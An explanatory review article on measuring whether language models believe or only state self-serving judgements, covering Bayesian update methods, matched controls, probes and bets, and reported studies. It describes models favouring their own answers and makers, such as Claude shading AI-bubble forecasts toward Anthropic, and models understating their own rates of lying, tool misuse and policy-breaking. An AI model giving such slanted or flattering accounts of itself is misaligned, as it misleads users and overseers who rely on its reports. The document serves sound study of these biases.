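# Do language models believe their self-serving judgements, or only state them?

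## What is a self-serving distortion, and how can a model's belief be measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People also ask them for judgements, such as how likely an event is, whether a piece of code is safe, or which of two answers is right. Some of these judgements involve evidence about the model's own earlier answers, its behaviour or the company that built it. Researchers have found that models often judge such evidence more favourably than the same evidence about someone else. It is much harder to establish whether a model believes these favourable judgements or only states them.

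In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. If the model picked 25.3, they might tell it in a second prompt that another language model, with a stated accuracy of 70% on these questions, had picked 16.8, and then let it change its answer. The researchers made up this adviser and its answers. When the model could see its own earlier answer, it switched in 39.2% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, averaged over advisers with stated accuracies from 50% to 100%. When the researchers replaced the earlier answer with "xx", it switched in 85.0%.

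The researchers then told the model that a different language model had given the answer, and seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to switch. Its overall switching rate was 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, compared with 13.1% and 32.5% for its own answer.

When its own answer was hidden, the model overreacted, lowering its confidence about 2.6 times as far as an ideal reasoner would have. For the experiment with the relabelled answer, the results include only how often the model switched, not how confident it was. These findings therefore don't establish that the model revises its confidence properly for other people's answers and barely at all for its own. Defining "properly" requires a definition of belief and a standard for revising it.

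### Belief as a number, and how evidence should move it

In this literature, a belief is the degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, in a claim such as "my answer is correct". Using the word does not imply that a model is or isn't conscious. Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability from its earlier value (the prior) to its updated value (the posterior).

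The rule is easiest to use in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, use this form because each piece of evidence then adds a fixed amount, whatever the prior was. For an adviser who picks one of two answers and is right with probability q, the update is:

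log-odds(posterior) = log-odds(prior) ± log(q/(1−q))

with a plus sign if the adviser agrees and a minus sign if the adviser disagrees.

If a model is 60% confident in its answer, its prior log-odds are log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, using natural logarithms. Advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should shift them by log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If the adviser disagrees, the log-odds should fall to 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, a probability of 0.39, so the model should now think its answer is more likely wrong than right. If the adviser agrees, they should rise to 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25 (from unrounded figures), a probability of 0.78.

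The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset, and two such models might well make the same mistakes. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

In the example, both pieces of advice move the log-odds by 0.85, but the probability falls by 21 points in one case and rises by 18 in the other. The mismatch gets worse as the starting probability moves away from 0.50. An even-handed model that starts at 0.30 rises 20 points after agreement and falls only about 15 after disagreement, so it would seem to favour agreement if the changes were measured in percentage points. At a prior of 0.90, the same model falls 11 points after disagreement and rises 5 after agreement, so it would seem to favour disagreement.

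A self-serving asymmetry exists when evidence that favours the model, its answer or its maker moves the measured belief more than equally strong evidence against them. Its size is the upward shift in log-odds minus the size of the downward shift, which is zero for an ideal Bayesian.

### Which self?

"Self" means several different things in these experiments, and a model may not treat them alike. In the latitude study, "self" means the model's own answer to a factual question.

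A self-serving distortion can also concern the model's own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pushback, then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". Where a high rate was harmful, the models' figures for themselves were 0.15 lower. Direct self-reports also understated how often the models did these things when their behaviour was measured, which matters because a model that behaved better than the average agent would be right to give itself a lower figure. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) looked at single actions and found that models rate the same action more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it.

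The stake may instead belong to the company that made the model. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Only the name of the company changes between prompts. One user's investment has no bearing on whether the bubble pops, so the answer should not change. But Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, gives a lower probability when the company is Anthropic than when it is OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias on this question.

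Finally, a prompt can assign a model an identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models pair names such as "GPT" and "Gemini" with pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favoured its own name on the public website but not through the programming interface, where nothing in the prompt identified it. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. Pairing words is very different from weighing evidence, but at least in this task, the model's preference followed the identity it was given, which counts against the idea that it was protecting a fixed self.

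Most of these experiments compare how favourable a model's judgements are, not how it revises them. A model could start with too high an opinion of its maker and still respond evenly to good and bad news. To find an asymmetry in updating, researchers have to measure a belief before and after the model sees evidence for and against it, as Kumaran and colleagues did with advice.

### The matched control

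Models make many updating errors that have nothing to do with themselves and so aren't self-serving. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim sways models far more often when it appears to come from a credible outside source than when the user simply believes it. Arnold and colleagues ran a game in which a model had to decide how far to trust a stranger's report about a coloured chip. The model ignored the report entirely in 77% of sessions when the prompt described the stranger as a Black elementary-school boy, and in 17% when the boy was white, although the evidence was identical.

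There is also plain sluggishness. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, analyses reasoners whose new belief is a weighted mix of their old belief and the correct Bayesian one:

new belief = δ × prior + (1 − δ) × Bayesian posterior

With δ = 0.5, the 60%-confident model from earlier would end at 0.50 after disagreement and at 0.69 after agreement. Its confidence falls less after disagreement than it should, since the correct value is 0.39. But in log-odds its shifts after disagreement and agreement are nearly the same size (0.42 down, 0.39 up), so it is about equally slow to learn in both directions. A good-news effect appears in Kovach's framework only if δ differs by signal, so that the reasoner discounts bad news more heavily than good.

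This is why a single stubborn response is weak evidence, and why researchers need a matched control that keeps the question and evidence the same but removes the model's stake. The residual asymmetry is what remains after subtracting the asymmetry in the control. In a made-up example, a model's belief in its answer starts at 0.60, rises to 0.78 when an adviser supports the answer, and falls only to 0.55 when the adviser opposes it. The upward shift is 0.85 and the downward shift 0.20, so the asymmetry is about 0.64. In the control, the answer is credited to another model, and the belief rises to 0.78 and falls to 0.45, an asymmetry of 0.24. The residual asymmetry is therefore 0.40, and only this part is due to the answer being the model's own.

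Subtracting the control result can also reveal a self-serving asymmetry. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even when it could not see its own earlier answer. A general error like that offsets a self-serving asymmetry, so a researcher who ran no control could miss the asymmetry completely.

Good controls are hard to build, though. When Kumaran and colleagues credited the visible answer to another model, their prompt added that this model's accuracy was "unknown", but the example prompt for the model's own answer has no such remark. A reasoner might be more willing to give up an answer of unknown quality, whoever gave it, so the remark could account for some of the effect. I would still bet that ownership is the main cause, given how completely the effect vanished when the answer was credited to another model.

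### Four channels for reading a belief

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly. Researchers infer it through one of four channels, each with its own demands on access.

The simplest measure is the **stated probability**, also called verbalized confidence. The researcher asks the model how confident it is, and the model writes a number or picks a label. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used both a 0–100 scale and ten labelled classes. This method requires only the ability to send and receive text, so it is the only confidence measure available for many widely used models.

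A **token log-probability** is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a possible next token. Before producing each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma complete the phrase "My answer is:", divided the scores for "a" and "b" by 3.3, and compared them. They chose this constant for Gemma using separate questions, so that its confidence matched its accuracy as closely as possible. The method requires access to the logits, which some companies withhold. The same team could count how often OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer but could not measure its confidence.

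**Betting-style choices** rely on an old idea in decision theory, also used in Kovach's model, that a person's beliefs are the probabilities that explain their choices between acts with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and abstaining earns nothing. A model that maximizes its expected score should answer only if its confidence exceeds two thirds. Varying the penalty narrows the range in which its confidence could lie. This method requires only text access, but the inference works only if the points affect the model's choices in the way the researcher assumes. Kumaran used a simpler version without explicit odds, in which the model either commits its answer to a fictitious user or abstains.

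A **linear probe** uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its output. The researcher records the activations and fits a weighted sum of them to predict some quantity, such as whether an answer is correct. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the activations worked best, and replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network did not improve the results. Probing requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

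### Belief, report or artifact

An asymmetry in any of these channels has three possible explanations. Under biased updating, the model revises the belief itself unevenly. Under biased reporting, it revises the belief evenly but expresses it with a slant in at least one channel. Under an elicitation artifact, the wording, response scale or analysis creates an apparent asymmetry, such as the apparent self-serving bias that results from measuring updates in percentage points. The three should differ in which channels they affect, and they need different fixes.

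If an apparent distortion is an artifact, the researcher should fix the measurement, not the model. If the model's reports are slanted, a developer might train it to state better numbers. That training would do little for a slanted belief, because the model could learn to write "60%" instead of "80%" and still use the old, inflated estimate to decide whether to double-check its work. Training on reports can also have side effects. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour, its predictions of that behaviour could improve, but the behaviour also changed, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

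Biased reporting, by contrast, harms the user, who receives a worse number than the model could have supplied. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) documents a similar gap in a forecasting model that had no stake in the questions. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 were correct only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as calibration error, was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a linear probe of the activations. The comparison slightly favors the probe because it was trained on correctness, but the activations did contain better information than the model reported.

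The investor in Betley and colleagues' test has no such probe. When the company is Anthropic, Claude often mentions a conflict of interest but rarely admits that its estimate is biased. The investor cannot tell from one answer what the estimate would have been if the question had named another company.

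## What would biased updating, biased reporting and an artifact each predict?

Biased updating, biased reporting and an elicitation artifact can all produce the same inflated number. Measuring the belief through several channels should distinguish them, but only if the researcher knows what each explanation predicts. Working out those predictions requires a measure of how much weight a model gives to good and bad news. Economists have already developed such a measure to study people.

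### Weighing good and bad news

Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, asked students how likely they were to have scored in the top half of their group on a test, then showed them signals that were right 70% of the time. They analysed the replies with a regression, which finds the coefficients that make an equation fit the data best. Applied to a model's confidence in an answer, the equation is:

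posterior log-odds = δ × prior log-odds + β_good × favourable evidence + β_bad × unfavourable evidence

The evidence terms are the shifts given by Bayes' rule. For the 70% adviser, the favourable evidence term is +0.85 when the adviser agrees, and the unfavourable evidence term is −0.85 when the adviser disagrees. Each term is zero otherwise.

β_good and β_bad are the weights that the model gives to the two kinds of news. At a weight of 1, its log-odds move as far as they should. At 0.5 they move half as far, at zero the news has no effect, and at a negative weight they move the wrong way. The coefficient δ is the weight on the prior. If it is below 1, the model loses part of its earlier opinion and drifts towards a probability of 0.5 whatever the adviser says. An ideal Bayesian has a value of 1 for all three.

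A model under-reacts in general when both β's are below 1, and it updates asymmetrically when they differ. Either can happen without the other. Buser and colleagues' students gave good and bad news almost identical weights, about 0.40 each, on tasks where they never moved their estimates in the wrong direction. They learned very slowly from both. With the other tasks included, the weights were 0.36 for good news and 0.25 for bad, so whether the researchers found an asymmetry depended on which data they analysed.

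Language models make general updating errors too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models not yet trained to be chatbots, the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayes' rule. Some errors are overreactions. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice but moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues measured changes in confidence, not β's, but their results suggest that real weights can exceed 1, and can differ a lot even when the model has no visible answer to defend.

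In terms of the regression, the residual asymmetry is:

residual asymmetry = (β_good − β_bad) in the self condition − (β_good − β_bad) in the control

For the 70% adviser, multiplying this by 0.85 converts it from weights into log-odds.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports that language models learned more from outcomes that beat their expectations than from outcomes that fell short, but only when the prompt implied that the model was choosing. For options the model had not chosen, the pattern reversed. Without these comparisons, the result would have looked like a general preference for good news. The paper's simulations also suggest that uneven learning was rational in those tasks, so it wasn't clearly a mistake. *Managing Self-Confidence* reports that in people, too, both asymmetry and under-reaction are much weaker when the feedback has no bearing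 on the ego.

### A worked example

Take the model from before, which is 60% confident in its answer and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Assume that δ is 1 throughout. In the control, where the prompt credits the answer to another model, suppose that both kinds of news get a weight of 0.8:

- after agreement: 0.405 + 0.8 × 0.847 = 1.08, a probability of 0.747
- after disagreement: 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.847 = −0.27, a probability of 0.432

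An ideal Bayesian would end at 0.778 and 0.391, so the model under-reacts both times. But it under-reacts equally, and its asymmetry in the control is zero.

Now suppose the answer is the model's own. Agreement still gets a weight of 0.8 and takes the model to 0.747, but disagreement gets only 0.4:

- after disagreement: 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.07, a probability of 0.517

The residual asymmetry is (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.4 in weight, or 0.34 in log-odds. In probability, the model is 8.4 percentage points more confident in its own answer after disagreement than it would be in someone else's. The gap between 0.517 and the Bayesian 0.391 is 12.5 points, but a third of that arises because the model updates too little about any answer.

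In the example, disagreement lowers the model's belief that an answer is right to below 0.5 when another model gave the answer, but the belief stays above 0.5 when the answer is its own.

However, 0.747 and 0.517 alone would not show that the model discounts bad news. It would end at the same two numbers if it gave both kinds of news a weight of 0.6 and seeing that the answer was its own added 0.17 to its log-odds. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) rules out such a constant boost in a study of human updating, on the grounds that nobody should change their mind without any information, but language models may do so. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it. After they allowed for this boost, opposing advice still moved the model about twice as far as it should have. So in that experiment, Gemma seems to have stuck with its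 answers because of the boost and not because it discounted the advice.

Testing with an adviser who is right half the time can distinguish the two explanations. This adviser provides no evidence, so a model that only discounts bad news should stay at 0.60, while a model with the constant boost should rise to 0.64.

Assuming the wrong weight on the prior, δ, can also create a false asymmetry between good and bad news. If δ is 0.5 and both kinds of news get a weight of 0.8, a researcher who assumes that δ is 1 will calculate weights of 0.56 for good news and 1.04 for bad, and will conclude that the model is biased against itself. Gonzalez-Fernandez found this kind of problem in real data, where some people who seemed to update according to what they wanted to be true no longer seemed to once the equations allowed for their reactions to streaks. To estimate δ separately, researchers need questions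 on which the model starts with different levels of confidence.

### What each channel should show

Suppose a researcher has dealt with these problems and finds that the model states 0.517 after disagreement about its own answer and 0.432 in the control.

If the cause is biased updating, the model's actual confidence in its answer is about 0.517, and every response that depends on that confidence should reflect it. The model should accept a bet that wins one point if its answer is right and loses one if it is wrong, because its confidence is above one half.

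If the model's reporting is biased, its belief has fallen to 0.432 and only the number it states is too high. The token log-probabilities and the probe should then give about 0.432, and the model should decline the bet while telling the user that its answer is probably right.

If the gap is an artifact, it depends on some detail of the measurement. It should vanish or change sign when the researcher rewords the question, replaces a 0–100 scale with verbal labels, or calculates the updates in log-odds instead of percentage points.

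The table gives the predictions for the model's own answer after the adviser disagrees. The predictions in the token row are for log-probabilities that the researcher has already rescaled to match the model's accuracy.

| Channel | Biased updating | Biased reporting | Elicitation artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | About 0.517 | About 0.517 | About 0.517 with one wording or scale; with another, the gap from the control vanishes or reverses |
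| Token log-probability | About 0.517 | About 0.432 | Any gap changes with the surrounding prompt |
| Even-odds bet on the answer | Accepts | Declines | Any gap changes with the framing of the bet |
| Linear probe | About 0.517 | About 0.432 | Any gap changes with the probe's training data or the analysis |

This table is an aid to reasoning. Its numbers follow from the made-up weights in the example, not from an experiment, and real readings would be noisier.

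The stated probability alone is not enough to distinguish biased updating, biased reporting and an artifact. A researcher with only text access can make some progress by rewording the question to check for an artifact and then offering the bet.

Artifacts can easily be larger than 8.4 points. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions, then used token probabilities to score the same answers after different prompts. The answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

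One comparison shows how an artifact can look like self-favouritism. For each question, it used two answers that the same model had written under different prompts. An answer scored 0.187 higher than the other when both were scored after the prompt that had produced it, but the two scored almost the same after the bare question. Self-interest cannot explain the difference, because both answers were the model's own. The likely reason is that the model writes whatever is most probable after a given prompt, so its answer scores well after that prompt. A researcher who compared a model's fresh answer with one from another model could find the same advantage and mistake it for bias.

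Most of the shift in Kim and Kang's experiments came from changing the instruction in the prompt. So the self condition and the control should use the same instruction and differ only in whose answer it is.

The bet also needs a control. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) considers a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is worth taking at any probability above 33%. The model may be using the same belief in both replies but translating it badly into one of them, which makes the replies look incoherent. In the paper's results, such mismatches were much less common in the most capable models.

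Suppose our model is cautious and accepts even-odds bets only when its confidence is above 0.55. It would decline the bet at both 0.517 and 0.432, and we would wrongly conclude from the table that its reporting is biased. To avoid this error, we can offer a range of odds in both conditions and find where the model starts to accept. If its caution is constant in log-odds, it will accept bets on its own answer that break even at probabilities up to 0.47, but only up to 0.38 in the control. These limits still differ by 0.34 in log-odds, the same as the asymmetry in the belief.

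### Information that the model has but does not use

The table assumes that the model has a single belief and that the probe finds it. But the probe may recover 0.432 from information in the activations that doesn't affect anything the model does. In that case, the model would state 0.517 and accept the bet, while the probe would give 0.432. A researcher who looked only at the stated probability and the probe would diagnose biased reporting, and might wrongly expect the model to refuse the bet.

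The probe may also cause part of the difference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that the labels used to train probes bring in outside information. A probe could learn to combine scattered clues in the activations into an estimate that the model itself never forms.

Yamin and colleagues use a different test, which needs only the model's outputs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model used in its decision, the decisions should not help predict which patients with the same stated probability have the condition. They did help, though only slightly for the strongest models, so the models had used some information that their stated probabilities left out.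 The test would not detect information that could improve a probe's predictions but that the model did not use in its decisions.

This test can also miss a self-serving report if the researcher examines only the model's own answers. If the model inflates its confidence in those answers by a consistent rule, the inflated numbers still contain all the information in the belief, on a different scale.

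Mixing the model's own answers with control answers from another model should reveal whether it overstates its belief in its own. Suppose it states 0.517 for both its own answer and the other model's, but its belief in its own is 0.432. It will then bet on the other model's answer but not on its own. If its beliefs are reasonably accurate, the answers it bets on will also be right more often than the ones it declines, even though the stated probabilities are identical.

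### Outputs that share a slant

A model's outputs can also agree with each other but all misrepresent its belief. Suppose its belief falls to 0.432 after disagreement, but training has taught it to stand by its answers. It states 0.517, its token probabilities favour its answer, and it accepts the bet. All three results match the biased updating column, even though the belief changed by the right amount relative to the control. A probe might reveal the lower number, unless the researcher trained it to predict the model's stated confidence, in which case it would learn the same bias.

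Large models can produce uneven updates without having revised any belief unevenly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that when researchers told large models to follow various rules for updating, including one for motivated reasoning, their replies showed the patterns each rule predicts. A regression on those replies would find uneven weights because the researchers had asked for them. A slant can also appear without such an instruction. Yamin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could systematically distort the probabilities a model states, and the same training might affect its choices.

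Another objection to bets is that the model might accept the bet at 0.432 out of loyalty to its own answer, not because it expects to win. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their framework, an agent's preferences may depend on its action and on the truth, but not on other details, such as who gave the answer. Without some assumption like this, a suitable set of preferences could explain any pattern of choices without any beliefs. But for self-serving bias, this assumption excludes one of the main alternative explanations.

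A shared slant and unused information can produce the same readings, with 0.517 in every output and 0.432 in the probe. The two explanations differ in which number counts as the belief. Smolin and Wilder describe interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a model that talks and bets as if its confidence were 0.517 believes 0.517, so the apparent shared slant is biased updating.

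I think this is right if the slant affects everything the model does, but training may have slanted only some of its behaviour. A researcher could look at behaviour that doesn't resemble a question about confidence, such as how much the model relies on a disputed answer later in a task. If it relies on its own answer no more than on another model's, it still uses the lower number in some of its behaviour, and the slant is limited to the outputs the researcher measured first. If it relies on its own answer more, that is evidence for biased updating, although a preference for its own work could have the same effect.

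## What self-serving asymmetries appear in what models state?

Most evidence for self-serving distortion consists of numbers that models write, because anyone who can send a prompt can collect them. A typical experiment changes one detail that gives the model a stake, such as a company's name, and compares the answers.

### Forecasts that mention the model's maker

Betley and colleagues ran two forecasting tests in which only the company varied. One of them, AI Bubble, is the investor's question described earlier. The user hopes that the named company (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI) will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A low probability that the bubble pops within five years is good news for that company. The user hopes for a low estimate whichever company the prompt names, so a model that only told users what they wanted to hear would lower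 its estimate equally for all six.

In AGI Tweet, the user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, argues that they are not the way to AGI. The post tags one of the six companies. The user asks how likely it is that large language models from any company will lead to AGI by about 2035. A model that answers with a high probability defends the technology that the tagged company sells.

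The researchers wrote three versions of each question and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of version and company. Another model extracted the final estimate from each answer, and the researchers discarded answers without a single clear figure.

The table shows how many percentage points the estimates moved in favour of the model's own maker when the prompt named that maker instead of another company. Negative numbers mean the estimates moved against the maker. The three versions are always listed in the order plain, formal, casual.

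| Model | AI Bubble, average | AI Bubble, by wording | AGI Tweet, average | AGI Tweet, by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.2 | +3.4, +1.1, +4.9 | +2.8 | +2.6, +1.3, +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.5 | +5.0, +8.1, +6.5 | +3.2 | +2.2, +1.4, +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.3 | +0.1, +3.5, +3.7 | +0.8 | +2.4, +0.4, −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.1 | −1.0, 0.0, +0.7 | −0.2 | −1.2, −0.5, +1.0 |
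| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −0.6, +0.7, +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3, −0.1, −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.2 | −1.7, −1.3, −0.5 | −3.9 | −2.5, +0.4, −9.7 |

On average, all three Claude models favour Anthropic in both tests, although Opus 4.6 barely does so in AGI Tweet. The GPT models lean one way or the other depending on the wording, and average close to zero. Gemini leans slightly against Google.

Even Claude's preference is modest. The largest average gap is 6.5 points, which equals about 0.26 in log-odds if the estimates are near 50%. That is less than a third of the shift that an adviser who is right 70% of the time should produce.

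Gemini has the largest gap in the table. Its estimate fell by 9.7 points when the casual version of AGI Tweet tagged Google. Naming a company can therefore move a forecast by nearly ten points without any favouritism towards the model's maker, which is a reason to be careful with Claude's smaller gaps.

### How solid is Claude's preference for Anthropic?

A critic reanalysed the released AI Bubble answers from Opus 4.8 and argued that they support a weaker conclusion than their number suggests. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. With 1,000 answers to each wording, random variation between answers hardly matters, but three wordings are a tiny sample of the ways a user could ask. Treating the wordings as the sample, the critic got a t-statistic (the average gap divided by its standard error) of −2.29. With only three wordings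 (two degrees of freedom), a result is significant at the 5% level only if the t-statistic is below −4.30 or above 4.30.

The researchers agreed that twenty wordings would have been a better test. They added that they don't mention wordings in their headline claim, so a reader could just as well take it to describe one particular phrasing. This defence is weak, because most people who read that Claude favours Anthropic will assume that it does so across more than a few wordings.

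The published figures provide a stronger one. The same test on the AI Bubble gaps in the table, which compare Anthropic with the other five companies together, gives −2.8 for Opus 4.8 and −7.3 for Opus 4.7, which is comfortably significant even with three wordings. Both models also favour Anthropic in all six wordings across the two tests. If each wording were equally likely to favour either side, a given model would favour Anthropic in all six one time in 64.

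The critic's other point, about the comparison between companies, is harder to answer. Opus 4.8 gave roughly the same low estimate for Google as for Anthropic, and which was lower depended on the wording. Gemini, which Anthropic did not make, also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic. GPT-5.5 treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. The critic then measured how far naming a company moved each model's estimate from the one it gave when no company was named. Naming Anthropic moved Gemini's estimate in the same direction as Claude's, and by most of the same amount.

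This amounts to using another company's model as the matched control. If Gemini also lowers its estimate when the question names Anthropic, then much of Claude's gap must come from something other than Claude's connection to the company. A model might treat the question as partly about whether this particular company would survive a crash. According to the critic, subtracting Gemini's gap from Claude's leaves a gap smaller than the differences between the three wordings. But the critic also doubted that any of the models is a neutral judge, and without one it is hard to know how much to subtract.

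The researchers accepted that models sometimes reinterpret the question this way, and had checked the models' reasoning for it. Answers that weigh the named company's own prospects are common enough to account for all of Gemini's lean against Google, but not for Claude's lean towards Anthropic. The researchers also pointed to AGI Tweet, where the company appears only as a tag and the question covers every company, which leaves less room to reinterpret it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favour Anthropic there by about three points.

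AGI Tweet is therefore the better evidence, and three points is a more believable estimate of the bias than 6.5. However, Gemini and GPT also raise their estimates for Anthropic in that test, which makes the evidence somewhat less convincing.

### Company loyalty beyond forecasts

Favouritism can also affect what a model mentions. In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. A second model scored each paper's description from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving). All the Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. The models gave no probabilities, so a habit of rounding or inflating numbers cannot explain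 this result.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested thirteen models on stories about controversies at AI companies and estimated each model's partiality towards its own maker. The 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero for every model except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose interval included zero. GPT-5.5 had shown no overall bias in the forecasting tests, but here its partiality was 0.031, close to the 0.037 of Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that the contrast between a loyal Claude and a neutral GPT does not hold in general. Three models from xAI and one from DeepSeek had much larger values, the highest being 0.183 for Grok 4.20.

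The intervals do not correct for testing thirteen models at once, so one or two of the smallest effects could be due to chance. Still, a model can clearly give a neutral forecast about the AI bubble without being neutral about its maker's scandals.

### Favouritism that follows the assigned identity

Claude and Gemini differ in far more than who made them, which limits what comparing them can show. Lehr and colleagues instead kept the model the same and changed which model the prompt identified it as.

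In the word-pairing task described earlier, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 53% of pairings when the prompt gave it no identity, close to the 50% expected with no preference. It did so in 94% of pairings when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a language model the researchers had invented, so GPT-4o could not have learned about it in training.

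The preference extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when assigned the identity of ChatGPT and in 10% when assigned that of a rival model. With chief executives, the model's existing opinions also affected its choices. It preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under both identities, but it favoured Altman in 38% of pairings as ChatGPT and 9% as a rival.

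In later experiments on ratings that could matter in practice, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed medical chatbots for a hospital, security software built on one of the models, and job candidates who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another. The assigned identity again affected the ratings, by anywhere from almost nothing to about half a point.

GPT-4o's safety ratings show why it helps to test both identities. As ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. As Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Averaged over the two identities, it preferred the Gemini-powered chatbot by 0.20 points, and each identity shifted the comparison by 0.35 points towards the matching chatbot. Testing only the true identity would have shown a bias of 0.15 points, less than half of the effect.

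Testing Gemini only under its true identity would have made it look biased against itself. When the prompt correctly identified it, Gemini rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot 0.14 points above a Gemini-powered one. When the prompt told it that it was Claude, the gap grew to 0.38. Being told it was Gemini therefore improved the Gemini-powered chatbot's relative rating, but not enough to overcome the model's preference for the Claude-powered one.

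In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. The four exceptions all came from Gemini, which showed no clear preference in three and favoured the other option in one. Switching the identity always changed the ratings in the expected direction, and the change was statistically significant in 11 of 12 experiments.

Trained loyalty to one company does not easily explain these results, since GPT-4o stopped favoring OpenAI once a line of text identified it as Gemini. The results fit better with a general association between "me" and "good", but they also fit with role-play. A model that reads "You are Gemini" may write what a character called Gemini would write, which plausibly includes praise for its own products. In that case, the ratings might have little to do with how safe the model expects the chatbot to be.

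The job-candidate test has another weakness. Telling the model that it is ChatGPT also tells it which chatbot the executive consults. A candidate who dismisses the tool the company already uses might reasonably get a lower rating. This explanation fits the results for the hospital's chatbots less well, and the effects there were at least as large.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old, so newer models may not respond as strongly. A simple test would be to run AI Bubble on Claude with a prompt that identifies it as GPT. If Claude then favoured OpenAI, its apparent bias towards Anthropic would come from the identity given in the prompt.

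### Predictions about itself and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar found a self-serving shift in models' predictions about their own conduct. For each behaviour, the table gives the predicted rate minus the measured rate, for the models themselves and for "capable AI agents in general", averaged over up to twelve model configurations. Zero is accurate, and a negative number means the prediction was too low. The researchers left out configurations whose behaviour on a test was nearly constant or too noisy to score. Because of rounding, the last column does not always equal the difference between the other two.

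| Behaviour | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to earn points | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.32 |
| Breaking policy as an agent | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
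| Serious misconduct in extreme scenarios | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Answering correctly | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

The models predicted lower rates of each of the six kinds of misbehaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. They predicted higher rates of correct answers for themselves, so they were not simply giving smaller numbers whenever the question said "you". On a measure of demographic bias where neither direction is flattering, the wording made almost no difference.

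The models' predictions about themselves and about AI agents differed most, by 0.32, for choosing a wrong answer to earn points. On average, their predictions about themselves were nearly accurate in this case, while their predictions about AI agents were far too high. For misusing tools, the difference was only 0.06, but the models understated their own rate by 0.42. The size of this difference is therefore a poor guide to how misleading the self-report is.

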